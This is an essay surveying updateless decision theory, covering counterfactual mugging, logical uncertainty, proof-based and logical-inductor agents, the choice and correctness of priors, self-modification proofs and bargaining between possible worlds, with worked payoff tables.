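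Whether an updateless agent would refuse depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts and how much he demands. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer demands $1, approaches only people he expects to pay, and is wrong about 1% of people. A policy of paying costs $0.99 on average. A policy of refusing leads to ruin 1% of the time, which costs $10,000 on average, so an updateless agent would pay. It would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer were wrong about fewer than roughly one in a million people. If he demanded $20,000, it would refuse even at the 1% error rate, because paying would cost $19,800 on average. Schwarz's objection still applies to people who follow a policy of refusing and are ruined.

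One commenter replied that with a perfect predictor there would be no such people, because nobody who was going to refuse would be blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he had meant a predictor who is sometimes wrong. The commenter's reply wouldn't work for counterfactual mugging, because even if Omega is never wrong, half of the people whose policy is to pay will see the coin land tails and lose $100.

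### How to count who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case mainly on results. They say anyone would be glad to hear a beloved daughter followed their theory, because its followers get more of what they want. It would be strange, they argue, if the correct theory of rationality were one you had to hide from your children. The traditional answer is that a predictor who rewards irrational people will naturally make them rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they will choose, however they reach that choice, and anyone can choose to take one box.

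Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he thinks this is the wrong measure. He would compare how well people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there. In counterfactual mugging, people who would pay do better on average across everyone who plays, but among those who see tails, people who would refuse do better. Choosing between these comparisons already means choosing whether to judge people by prior or updated probabilities, so the results can't settle which standard to use. Schwarz similarly concedes that he can't prove his own test is the better one.

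Whom to count matters even more in another of Schwarz's examples. A man values existing, even miserably, and knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. Schwarz points out that followers of causal decision theory in this position have much better lives, but that comparison includes only people who were born. An updateless agent also gives weight to worlds where it never exists. Many people who already know they exist will find it hard to see why they should make themselves miserable for the sake of those worlds.

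Schwarz also thinks people can get many of the benefits without changing how they decide. If someone is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, causal decision theory tells them to refuse a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. He admits that such a person would still take both transparent boxes, but he says such situations practically never arise.

Another reply, which a reader raised with Schwarz, is that you can't be sure you are the real person and not a hypothetical version in someone's prediction. Schwarz answered that he was quite sure he was real. If you take the possibility seriously, it can give you a reason to pay Omega. Suppose that after heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating you in a world where the coin landed tails. When Omega asks for $100, you might be in that simulation. If you think this is as likely as not, and you care about what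 the real you receives, paying is again worth $4,950 on average. But an updateful agent could reason the same way, because it would no longer be certain that the real coin had landed tails. The reply therefore supports paying but not updatelessness, and it doesn't apply if Omega predicts you without simulating you.

### Keeping a commitment

One proposed compromise is to treat these decisions as cooperation with your past self. You resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to. If you later meet Omega and the coin lands tails, you pay because you made that resolution. You can agree with Schwarz that paying is irrational considered on its own and still think it was rational to become someone who pays.

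If resolving to pay is enough to bind you, much of the disagreement disappears, because causal decision theorists should approve of the resolution, as they do of other ways to bind yourself before the prediction. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the word "rational" applies to the payment or only to the resolution that led to it. People sometimes carry out resolutions they no longer feel like keeping, such as getting up early, but it is much less clear that anyone could keep one that required them to take a box with a bomb in it.

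The two accounts can still lead to different actions when the resolution comes too late. Suppose Omega tossed its coin and made any prediction it needed last year, and you first heard of these ideas this morning. Under UDT, you should pay if the coin landed tails. But you had made no resolution last year, so refusing wouldn't break a commitment. You could word this morning's resolution to cover past tosses too, but if you count only what the resolution can cause, you have no reason to, because it can't change last year's prediction and might cost you $100.

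## Does an algorithm's own reasoning count as new evidence?

An updateless agent has to work out its policy before it can follow it, and it can learn new facts while doing so. It needs outside data to learn how Omega's coin landed, but it could calculate the result itself if Omega used a digit of pi instead. The rule against revising probabilities after an observation doesn't specify how the agent should treat a fact it has calculated.

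Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking the reader for the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the answer, but nobody can carry out a calculation that long, so it seems sensible to give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an algorithm's own reasoning to count as new evidence. If you are certain of some axioms, the theory requires you to be certain of everything that follows from them. A commenter on the forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out that you therefore can't consistently be sure of the axioms of arithmetic and give the millionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being odd.

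Dai's agent gets probabilities of this kind from its "mathematical intuition", whose workings he left as an open problem. His formula for expected utility doesn't include how long the agent has been thinking. But the agent's estimates may differ between one second and one hour of calculation, even if it receives no new information from outside.

### A program with no input

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev proposed a way to do without the mathematical intuition. His agent and its world are both deterministic programs that take no input, so the agent has nothing to observe. The agent program returns a number that stands for an action. The world program runs the agent program and returns the resulting utility. The agent can read the code of both programs.

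Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, where returning 1 means taking only the closed box and returning 2 means taking both. The agent searches through every proof up to a certain length, looking for statements of this form:

If the agent returns A, the world returns U.

The algorithm then picks the statement with the highest utility U and returns its action A. Here it can prove that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000, so it returns 1.

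The agent never returns 2, so the premise of the second statement is false. In logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "if the agent returns 2, the world returns a billion dollars" is also true. The agent would make a bad choice if it proved that statement, but Slepnev argued that it can't. If it did, it would return 2 to get the billion, which would make the premise true. But the world's code returns $1,000 in that case, so the agent would have proved something false, which can't happen unless the proof system is faulty.

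*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains why it is hard to define what such an agent could have done. A deterministic agent takes exactly one action, so an accurate enough description of it gives every other action a probability of zero, and you can't condition on an event with probability zero. Slepnev's agent can compare its actions because it doesn't know which one it will take until it finishes reasoning. A comment under a follow-up post mentions a safeguard in which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take, so a consistent system can never prove that an action is impossible.

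Nesov followed up with *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), whose title refers to programs that take no input and so always give the same output. It changes the example so that the predictor runs a different program, which gives the same output as the agent but needn't resemble it. You can no longer see from the world's code that the prediction depends on the agent. The agent has to prove this too, so it learns by reasoning that its choice affects whether it gets the million.

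This agent reads nothing from outside, as an updateless algorithm should according to the 2010 argument about data sources. But it has to look for proofs to find out whether 1 or 2 is better, because it has no ready-made list of right decisions.

An agent can also determine a fact about itself by reasoning about it. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, posting as Cousin it, describes a program that looks for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. He believes that it returns 1, and Löb's theorem shows why. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. The program's code guarantees that it returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists if the search goes far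 enough. If the program had looked for 2 first, it would have returned 2 by the same argument. The proof therefore isn't evidence about a fact that was independent of the program's search.

Most real problems are too complicated for proofs, so an agent would have to use probabilities instead. A commenter under Slepnev's post showed that accurate probabilities can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the world returns $1,000 if the agent returns 1, and $5 otherwise. The agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to the statements "if I return 1, I get $1" and "if I return 2, I get $5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets $5, which is $995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because its premise is false.

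### A digit instead of a coin

In a version of counterfactual mugging for logical uncertainty, Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid when told it was even. If you can't calculate the digit, you might think odd and even equally likely, so paying is worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin. But suppose you then calculate the digit yourself and confirm that it is 8.

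*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega in its place, and the AI will receive the money. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program pays when asked amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts by writing a program that pays. Once the program has calculated the digit, the request may look to it like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, and it would refuse if it decided afresh using what it now knows. So an agent that wants to act as it would have programmed its successor to act has to keep using its original probabilities, even for mathematical facts that have become obvious.

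Dai had raised a related problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips controls a universe that could hold either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had a certain digit of pi been different, a machine whose only goal is to make staples would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. The staple machine now asks for control, arguing that both machines would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. Dai saw the same difficulty for people with different goals who are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, or let the AI work out the weights later, when it knows more of the relevant mathematics. He also asked whether they should bargain as though they knew less than they do.

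The obvious objection is that the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd, whereas a coin that landed tails might have landed heads. It therefore seems strange to give up money for the sake of a world where the digit is odd. One reader asked whether you would also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0 and offered the prize in case 0 was odd.

This objection doesn't defeat the argument about the successor, because the AI has to write the program before it does the calculation, when it can't tell which of the two worlds is impossible. The reader's example is different because an agent that understands the question is never unsure whether 0 is odd, so it would never have had a reason to commit itself to paying.

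A more serious objection is that the problem may not be well defined. The 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd, so if Omega used that digit it would have to work out whether you would have paid had the digit been even. If you always check, you would have found that it was odd. The answer depends on how Omega makes its prediction. It could tell a simulated version of you that the digit is even and let the simulation check for itself. Or it could also alter the simulation so that its calculation comes out even. Giving odd and even equal probabilities, the expected gains are:

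| What Omega does to the simulation | Pay whenever Omega asks | Check the digit and pay only if it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Tells it the digit is even | +$4,950 | +$5,000 |
| Also makes its calculation come out even | +$4,950 | $0 |

In the first case, checking is the better policy even under the original probabilities. If the digit is even, you learn this and keep your $100. If it is odd, the simulation finds that Omega's claim is false and pays, which wins you the $10,000. Using what you calculate therefore doesn't conflict with choosing by your prior.

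In the second case, the result of your calculation behaves like an observation. Your policy specifies what to do when you calculate "even", and the payoff when the digit is odd depends on that part of the policy. You also have a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. If you might be the altered simulation, calculating "even" doesn't prove that the digit is even.

You can avoid impossible worlds if Omega picks the digit's position at random. Then "the digit could have been odd" means Omega could have picked another position, such as the 10,001st, and the random position plays the coin's role.

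One commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega could look for a proof that you pay if the digit is even and a proof that you refuse if the digit is even, then believe the shorter one. This works if it is easy to prove things about you and hard to prove things about the digit. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, assuming it is even quickly leads to a contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that you refuse, so you could lose the prize through no fault of your own. The reply was that you might not need to pay anyway when the parity is easy to prove, since even an agent deciding in advance would have known it.

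Another commenter thought that logical uncertainty was a different kind of uncertainty. An updateless agent that makes an observation learns where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds. By doing a calculation, it can learn what those worlds are like, or whether one of them exists at all, which can change the value of the whole policy. The commenter leaned towards not paying but didn't know how an agent should balance its earlier and later views. This description of the difference seems right, but an agent that can't yet do the calculation would still write a successor that pays.

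### The unreliable calculator

The boundary between calculation and observation is also unclear. In another thought experiment from the forum, you have to answer on a test whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to work out. You have no reason to favour either answer. You type the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", so you write "even".

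Omega now asks you to choose what it will write on the test sheet in the branch where the calculator displayed "odd" after you typed in the same formula.

You might tell it to write "even". Q is the same number in both branches, and you are 99% sure it is even, so the calculator in the other branch has probably made a mistake. But these are the probabilities from before you used the calculator:

| | Calculator displays "even" | Calculator displays "odd" |
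|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Q is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Your instruction affects only the sheets in the right-hand column, where Q is odd 99% of the time. If you write "even" on your own sheet and have Omega write "odd" on the other, 99% of answers are correct on average. If you have "even" written on both, only half are. An updateless agent therefore tells Omega to write "odd", whereas an agent that updates on its own display would tell it to write "even".

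The difference has little to do with mathematics, because a calculator displaying a mathematical result can work just like any other instrument. One participant replaced Q with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner that is right 99% of the time. If the coin has the same side up in both branches, the probabilities and the answers don't change.

Other participants thought the answer depended on how the two branches were related. If Omega starts from your branch and forces the display to read "odd", the new display carries no information about Q, and you should say "even". If Omega instead visits one branch at random and copies that calculator's answer onto every sheet, there is a 99% chance that all the sheets are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong. If Omega leaves the sheets alone, it is certain that 99% of them are right. The average share of right sheets is the same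 in both cases, though one participant preferred leaving the sheets alone because it was less risky. The copying case doesn't apply to the original problem, where Omega comes only if your calculator displays "even".

A harder version replaces your calculator with a method that is wrong once in a trillion times. In the other branch, you have only an old calculator that is right 90% of the time, and it gives the opposite answer. By the same reasoning as before, you should trust the old calculator there, so you should have Omega write "odd" even though you have practically proved that Q is even.

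This holds only if the agent treats its proof as something that happened in its branch. If it instead works out the proof while choosing its policy, as part of its mathematical intuition, it gives "Q is odd" almost no weight in any branch and tells Omega to write "even". The same calculation therefore leads to opposite instructions depending on whether the agent's designer counts it as input or as reasoning.

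A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* described UDT as having its own "protected" ability to draw conclusions. It works out mathematics for itself instead of relying on what its observations suggest. This is fine for an agent with unlimited computing power, which doesn't need a calculator. But someone doing a long sum on paper has to keep rereading her earlier results, and it isn't obvious whether those are observations or part of her reasoning. It is more useful to ask whether the result could have been different in another branch that her decision affects. The old calculator's display could have been different, and so could her own calculation if Omega tampers with it.

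### Choosing a program instead of an answer

An agent could avoid the problem by never calculating digits of pi, but it would miss out on winnings from ordinary bets. Suppose you win $10 for correctly saying whether a digit is odd or even, and lose $10 if you're wrong. If you don't calculate the digit and your probability stays at one half, your expected gain is zero. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for a theory under which an agent pays Omega but still calculates the digit for a bet like this.

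Its solution uses UDT2, Dai's idea of an agent that chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an answer. For the ordinary bet, the best program is "calculate the digit, then say what you found", which wins $10 whether the digit is odd or even. For the mugging, if Omega predicts what the agent would do after calculating "even", the best program pays regardless of what the calculation shows. The agent compares the programs while it still treats both odd and even as possible.

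To make that comparison, the algorithm needs a way to give weight to mathematics that might be inconsistent. Workshop participants first tried building theories one axiom at a time, checking only that each theory had no short proof of a contradiction. Sometimes both an axiom and its negation led to a short contradiction, leaving no way to continue. They then tried scoring theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but this gave bad answers about what one statement would imply if it were true.

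The third attempt gives weights to theories that may be inconsistent, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even". Within each theory, the agent samples valid proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length. It counts how often each utility value comes up among proofs that start from "the agent runs program B" and end with a value for its utility. If shorter proofs are more likely to be sampled, absurd conclusions that need a long proof through a contradiction have little influence. With suitable weights, the agent pays in the mugging and calculates the digit for the ordinary bet. The post doesn't explain how to find such weights, and it calls the theory "UDT1.5" in case it turns out to be wrong.

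A later forum proposal defines updatelessness about mathematics by how much computing power the agent has when it chooses. An agent with very little power chooses a program to run later, when it has more. It uses any mathematical facts it can work out within its initial limit to make this choice, while other facts affect only what the program does when it runs.

This also happens when an ordinary agent rewrites itself before it has finished thinking. People on the forum call the result the "son of" the original agent. Updatelessness about calculation is therefore less exotic than it sounds, since any agent that can rewrite itself while its computing power grows may end up with it. But the proposal leaves open how the weaker agent should choose and how weak it should be.

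### Settling the policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) makes the idea more precise using a logical inductor, which estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements. It works like a betting market where simple programs trade on statements such as "the millionth digit of pi is even", and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices improve as the market runs, because traders can profit by correcting mistakes.

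Demski's agent lets the market run for a short time, f(n), and uses the prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that reads the prices at a much later time, n, and picks an action. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and the market will run for a million steps, the agent chooses its policy after about twenty steps.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the early market hasn't determined the digit, so paying looks like the best policy. The later market's prices may make it certain that the digit is even, but the agent still follows the policy and pays. This works if the digit is too hard for the early market to determine. You can cover easier digits by choosing the policy earlier, but then you have to trust the prices of a market that has had less time to correct its mistakes.

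The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. If the agent works out the prediction before deciding, it may as well take both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the closed box empty. Demski's agent can choose its policy before it knows the prediction. If the predictor has enough computing power to work out that early choice, the agent does best by choosing a policy of taking only the closed box.

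In another example, someone creates an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent finds planting them a nuisance but would rather do it than not exist. Demski's agent plants them if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. If it has already deduced this from its axioms or observed it, it may see no reason to plant them.

Demski thinks the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. His agents occasionally try a policy at random in order to learn, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses during one of these experiments, which leaves it with 0. Crossing deliberately would be safe, but the agent can reason as follows:

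1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing gets me 0.
2. Then I won't cross deliberately, so if I do cross, it must be an experiment.
3. The troll will blow up the bridge, and I will get 0.

The agent has now shown that if there is a proof that crossing gets it 0, then crossing does get it 0. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing gets it 0, so it stops crossing except as an experiment. Choosing the policy early only delays this, because f(n) keeps growing and the early market eventually finds the proof. If Demski is right, an agent can lose 5 units of utility by reasoning for too long. However, Demski hadn't checked every detail of the argument, and Paul Christiano, who had contributed to the 2013 workshop, said in the comments that he didn't believe it.

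Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose f. Richard Ngo later asked whether the agent could use an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to a stage that knows very little. He called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable", because an agent can choose too early, with too little information, or too late, with too much, and it can't tell in advance which information it will wish it had ignored. He seems right about a rule meant to work in every possible problem, but a particular f could still work well in the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski thought it would be better to use human intuitions about what to ignore.

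The choice is harder when several agents bargain. An agent that settles its policy first can ignore what the others decide, and they may learn its policy and have to adapt. Each agent therefore has a reason to think for less time, even though this makes its policy worse.

### Outgrowing an early mistake

The forum series that tries to adapt UDT to limited computing power examines whether an agent will be stuck forever with decisions it made when it knew very little. It measures the influence of an action in one situation by how much the action changes the probability of what happens in another. An influence of 0.03, for example, means that switching the action changes that probability by three percentage points.

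As a rough guide, the agent can compare the probability of being in its present situation with the influence its action there has on the start of the history, for example through predictors. If the probability is 0.2 and the influence is 0.03, doing well in the present situation should usually matter more. If the influence is larger, the agent's decision may depend mainly on what its earliest self wanted. The series suggests looking for designs where the ratio of influence to probability, averaged over a long history, shrinks to zero. Such an agent would still sometimes defer to its early self, but less and less often.

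These measurements are simplest when each action changes the probabilities by the same amount whatever the agent does elsewhere. Even then, the value of an action can depend on the rest of the policy. In one example, you can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. You get 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals your own probability, p, of choosing to fight. Your expected reward is:

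0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest when p is 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Fighting is a good idea only if you rarely do it, so you can't judge it without an estimate of your own policy. The series proposes that the agent start with such an estimate and move towards whichever action would improve the result slightly. This takes far less computation than comparing every policy, but the agent may end up with a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would be better.

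## Where does the fixed prior come from, and what happens if it is wrong?

An updateless agent pays Omega after tails because its prior gives heads a probability of one half. It would pay with any prior that gave heads more than 1/101, since the prize is a hundred times the payment. But suppose Omega's coin is weighted so that it lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and the agent's prior wrongly treats it as fair. A policy of paying then loses $89.90 on average. The agent still expects the policy to gain $4,950, and seeing tails doesn't change that figure.

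In ordinary problems, such as predicting balls from an urn, an updateless agent can learn from its observations just as well as an updateful agent can. The prior matters more when outcomes in one branch depend on what the agent does in another, because it determines how much the agent will give up in one branch for the sake of another.

### Whose prior is it?

In Dai's design, the builder chooses the prior. An agent could also keep the probabilities it had when it first started running. In discussions of counterfactual mugging, people usually read that the coin landed tails and instead reconstruct a prior in which heads and tails were equally likely.

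Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that this hides most of the difficulty, because a realistic agent has to learn that it is facing Omega and that the coin is fair. The claim that UDT pays therefore assumes that the agent has learned a fair amount about the world, has strong evidence that it is in Nesov's problem, and has nothing else in its prior that would change the decision. Demski doubts the last assumption.

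It is also unclear how far back the prior should go. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a critical forum post, reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about this. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent choosing from that position would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason.

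Deciding from an early prior doesn't always mean ignoring what you have learned since. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a counterfactual mugging for $10, with a prize of $100, where the coin may be weighted and every degree of weighting is equally likely. Omega first lets you watch some demonstration tosses. If there are ten and all land tails, the chance of tails on the toss that counts is 11/12, so on average a policy of paying costs $9.17 and wins $8.33.

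Whether you should pay depends on what Omega predicts. If it predicts what you would do after seeing those ten tosses, the best policy under the original prior is to refuse. If it instead averages over what you would do after every possible set of demonstration tosses, the best policy is to pay however the tosses land. An updateless agent can therefore start from a very early prior and still use later evidence where that helps, but only if its prior describes Omega correctly.

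### One toss, paid for every week

Demski's essay begins with a mugging that repeats every week forever. After a coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100, and you pay. A week later it asks again and explains that it is still using the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 each week, provided you would have paid that week after tails.

By the prior, each payment is still worth $4,950, so under UDT you should keep paying, assuming that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last. After a hundred weeks you have lost $10,000, and in the heads world you would have gained $1,000,000. Demski expects many people who would happily pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week. If you don't, he suggests replacing the coin with a digit of pi.

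One commenter thought UDT's answer in the example was fine, and another saw no real difference between the example and Omega coming once to ask for a recurring payment. Demski agreed that the example mainly appeals to people who already share his worry. It also shows little about wrong priors, because the coin really was fair and the agent that keeps paying was just unlucky.

### Lizard World

Demski's other example does involve a questionable prior. Suppose your prior gives probability 1/2 to Earth and 1/2 to Lizard World, where lizards highly value updateful behaviour. They will reward you if your policy, including what it would have you do on Earth, is the one an updateful agent would follow. You find yourself on Earth, the coin has landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100.

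Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the value of the lizards' reward. Assume that you are sure to meet Omega if you are on Earth. A policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth q × R. You should refuse if:

R > $4,950 × (1 − q)/q

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which you refuse on Earth |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/100 | $490,050 |
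| 1/1,000,000 | $4,949,995,050 |

If the probability of Lizard World is one in a million, the lizards have to offer nearly $5 billion. But that calculation treats meeting Omega on Earth as certain. If your prior probability for that is also only one in a million, the threshold falls back to just under $4,950. The threshold depends on how the probability of Lizard World compares with the probability of the problem you are actually in, and both may be tiny.

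You can be completely sure that you are on Earth and still refuse, because the lizards base their reward on what your policy prescribes there, which makes this another counterfactual mugging.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. The well-known Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Demski worries that a prior this broad will include many strange worlds that reward strange behaviour on Earth.

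A commenter replied that updateful agents have the same problem. Such an agent might believe that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski thought updateless agents were worse off. Evidence can lower an updateful agent's probability for a god, and people can correct its estimates of what different actions are worth. But evidence that an updateless agent is on Earth does not reduce the weight it gives the lizards.

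This is right about gods who leave evidence, but the commenter's god does nothing observable until the agent is dead. An updateful agent has to rely largely on a low prior probability for that god, just as an updateless agent does for the lizards.

Another commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards refusing, there might be one that punishes it, and the two could cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but still thought exact cancellation was unlikely, so an agent with a broad prior would probably often be influenced more by other possible worlds than by what it knew about its own.

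### Updating late

Demski proposes two conditions that would stop strange parts of an agent's prior from governing it permanently. P₀ is the prior, and Pₙ is the probability distribution the agent would have if it updated on its first n observations.

At each time t, **Eventual Learning** requires the agent to follow UDT using the probabilities P_f(t) instead of the original prior. The function f can grow slowly but must grow without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every fact it observes.

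**Learning-UDT** requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior as well as under each revised one.

Suppose an agent satisfies Eventual Learning by always using probabilities that are ten weeks out of date. If Omega comes every week about the same toss, it pays for ten weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, it goes on paying, because it never takes account of a toss that recent. These are the results over a hundred weeks for a single toss:

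| Agent | Weeks 1 to 10 | Weeks 11 to 100 | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |
| Updates ten weeks late | Pays | Refuses | $49,500 |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays | $495,000 |

The agent that updates late abandons its original plan. Before the toss, it would pay up to $445,500 to bind itself to keep paying for the other ninety weeks. Eventual Learning also doesn't limit how fast an agent updates, so an agent that updates on everything at once satisfies it too, although Demski wants slower updating.

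No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT if the weekly mugging on one toss goes on forever. Paying is best by P₀, but refusing is best by P₁, which includes the news of tails, so the agent's later decisions can't be best by both. An agent can satisfy the condition only if its prior limits how long one branch can affect another. The prior would have to rule out Omega's endless visits, or at least give them too little weight to matter. Demski doesn't know whether a prior can do this and still be broad enough to learn from.

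He presents the main objection as an argument with an imaginary Bayesian. An agent that updates, even late, will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. An agent whose prior excludes lasting links between branches needs a reason to think that no such links exist, and otherwise it is deluding itself. UDT departs from the best action on one branch only when it has a good reason, and both updating and excluding these links make the agent ignore good reasons.

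Demski grants that reality might contain lizards, but he replies that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good, which is just a premise in puzzles like Nesov's. This seems a fair reply about Lizard World, but it is less convincing about Omega's weekly visits, where the late updater has an accurate prior and still gives up most of the expected gain.

### Would an updateless agent keep its own rule?

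The man in the suit assumed that an updateless agent would not want to change. In 2024, Demski replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved this. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues offered some proofs, which they described as mathematical sketches. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it later, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a tiled floor.

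If an agent's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, then under UDT1.1, which chooses whole policies, rewiring itself is never strictly better. For any policy under which the agent rewires itself, say with a soldering iron, there is another under which it only pretends to use the iron and then behaves exactly as the rewired agent would have. Both policies have the same expected payoff because they produce the same outward behaviour.

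Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT1.1 chooses all its outputs in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a proof for agents that can't predict exactly what they will choose later, and UDT1 is closer to such an agent because it picks one output at a time. But UDT1 can fail to coordinate with itself, as it did with the two numbered copies, which would give it a reason to turn into UDT1.1.

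One of their proofs for UDT1 assumes such failures away. Their preferred proof makes five more detailed assumptions:

- A self-modification changes one other entry in the agent's policy and can't set off further modifications.
- Rewriting an entry is worth exactly as much as if the entry had been that way all along.
- The agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice it could specify now.
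- The action that looks best for one observation still looks best when the agent considers it together with its response to another.
- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT1, though it needn't know which actions it will choose.

Under these assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that the third assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own probabilities, which is hard to arrange without contradiction.

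A commenter on Demski's essay had already suggested how the result might fail. Suppose a person decides whether to program a machine to take some action, and a thousand years later a vastly more capable version of the machine decides for itself whether to take it. The person's choice is probably evidence about what other people will do, while the machine's choice is probably evidence about what other machines will do. If so, the person may not want to leave the decision to the machine. Demski replied that a proof would need an assumption that rules out this problem, and the assumption that only outward behaviour matters does so.

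In all these proofs, the agent evaluates self-modification by its own prior. An agent that gives Lizard World a probability of one half can satisfy the assumptions as easily as one with an accurate prior, and it will see no advantage in changing its rule. The results support the claim that an updateless agent needn't bind itself, but they don't help an agent with a bad prior.

### Bargaining between branches

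Another way to stop an agent paying forever is to treat the heads and tails worlds as two parties to a bargain. Demski gives a small example. You start with $500, and Omega will come five times about the same toss. Instead of averaging your wealth in the two worlds, you maximise the product of the two amounts:

| Times you pay | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
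| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best plan is to pay twice and then stop. Multiplying comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Under this rule, a party's gain is how much more it gets than it would if the talks failed, and Demski sets the payoff from failure at $0. If failure instead meant refusing Omega and keeping the $500, the tails party would lose by paying even once. Demski acknowledges that the tails party has no motive to bargain, because the heads party has nothing to offer it.

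He extended the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025) to an agent that doesn't know what it ought to value. His earlier essay imagined people building an AI to act on their own prior without being sure what that prior was. If they narrowed it down to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was right, and a plan that looked best under an equal mixture of the two might be catastrophic under the correct one.

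Slepnev didn't see why that required updating. If one envelope holds $100, another causes a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which, an updateless agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope, or leaves both alone if it has no time. Demski agreed that UDT handles cases like this. It has trouble when what the agent should value in one world depends on what happens in others.

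In the example from *Geometric UDT*, people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and a machine can quickly find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The middle column below covers people who care only about their own world, and the last column covers "nosy neighbours", who also want the same thing in the other world, even though people there value something else.

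| Policy | Expected value if people care about their own world | Expected value if they care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

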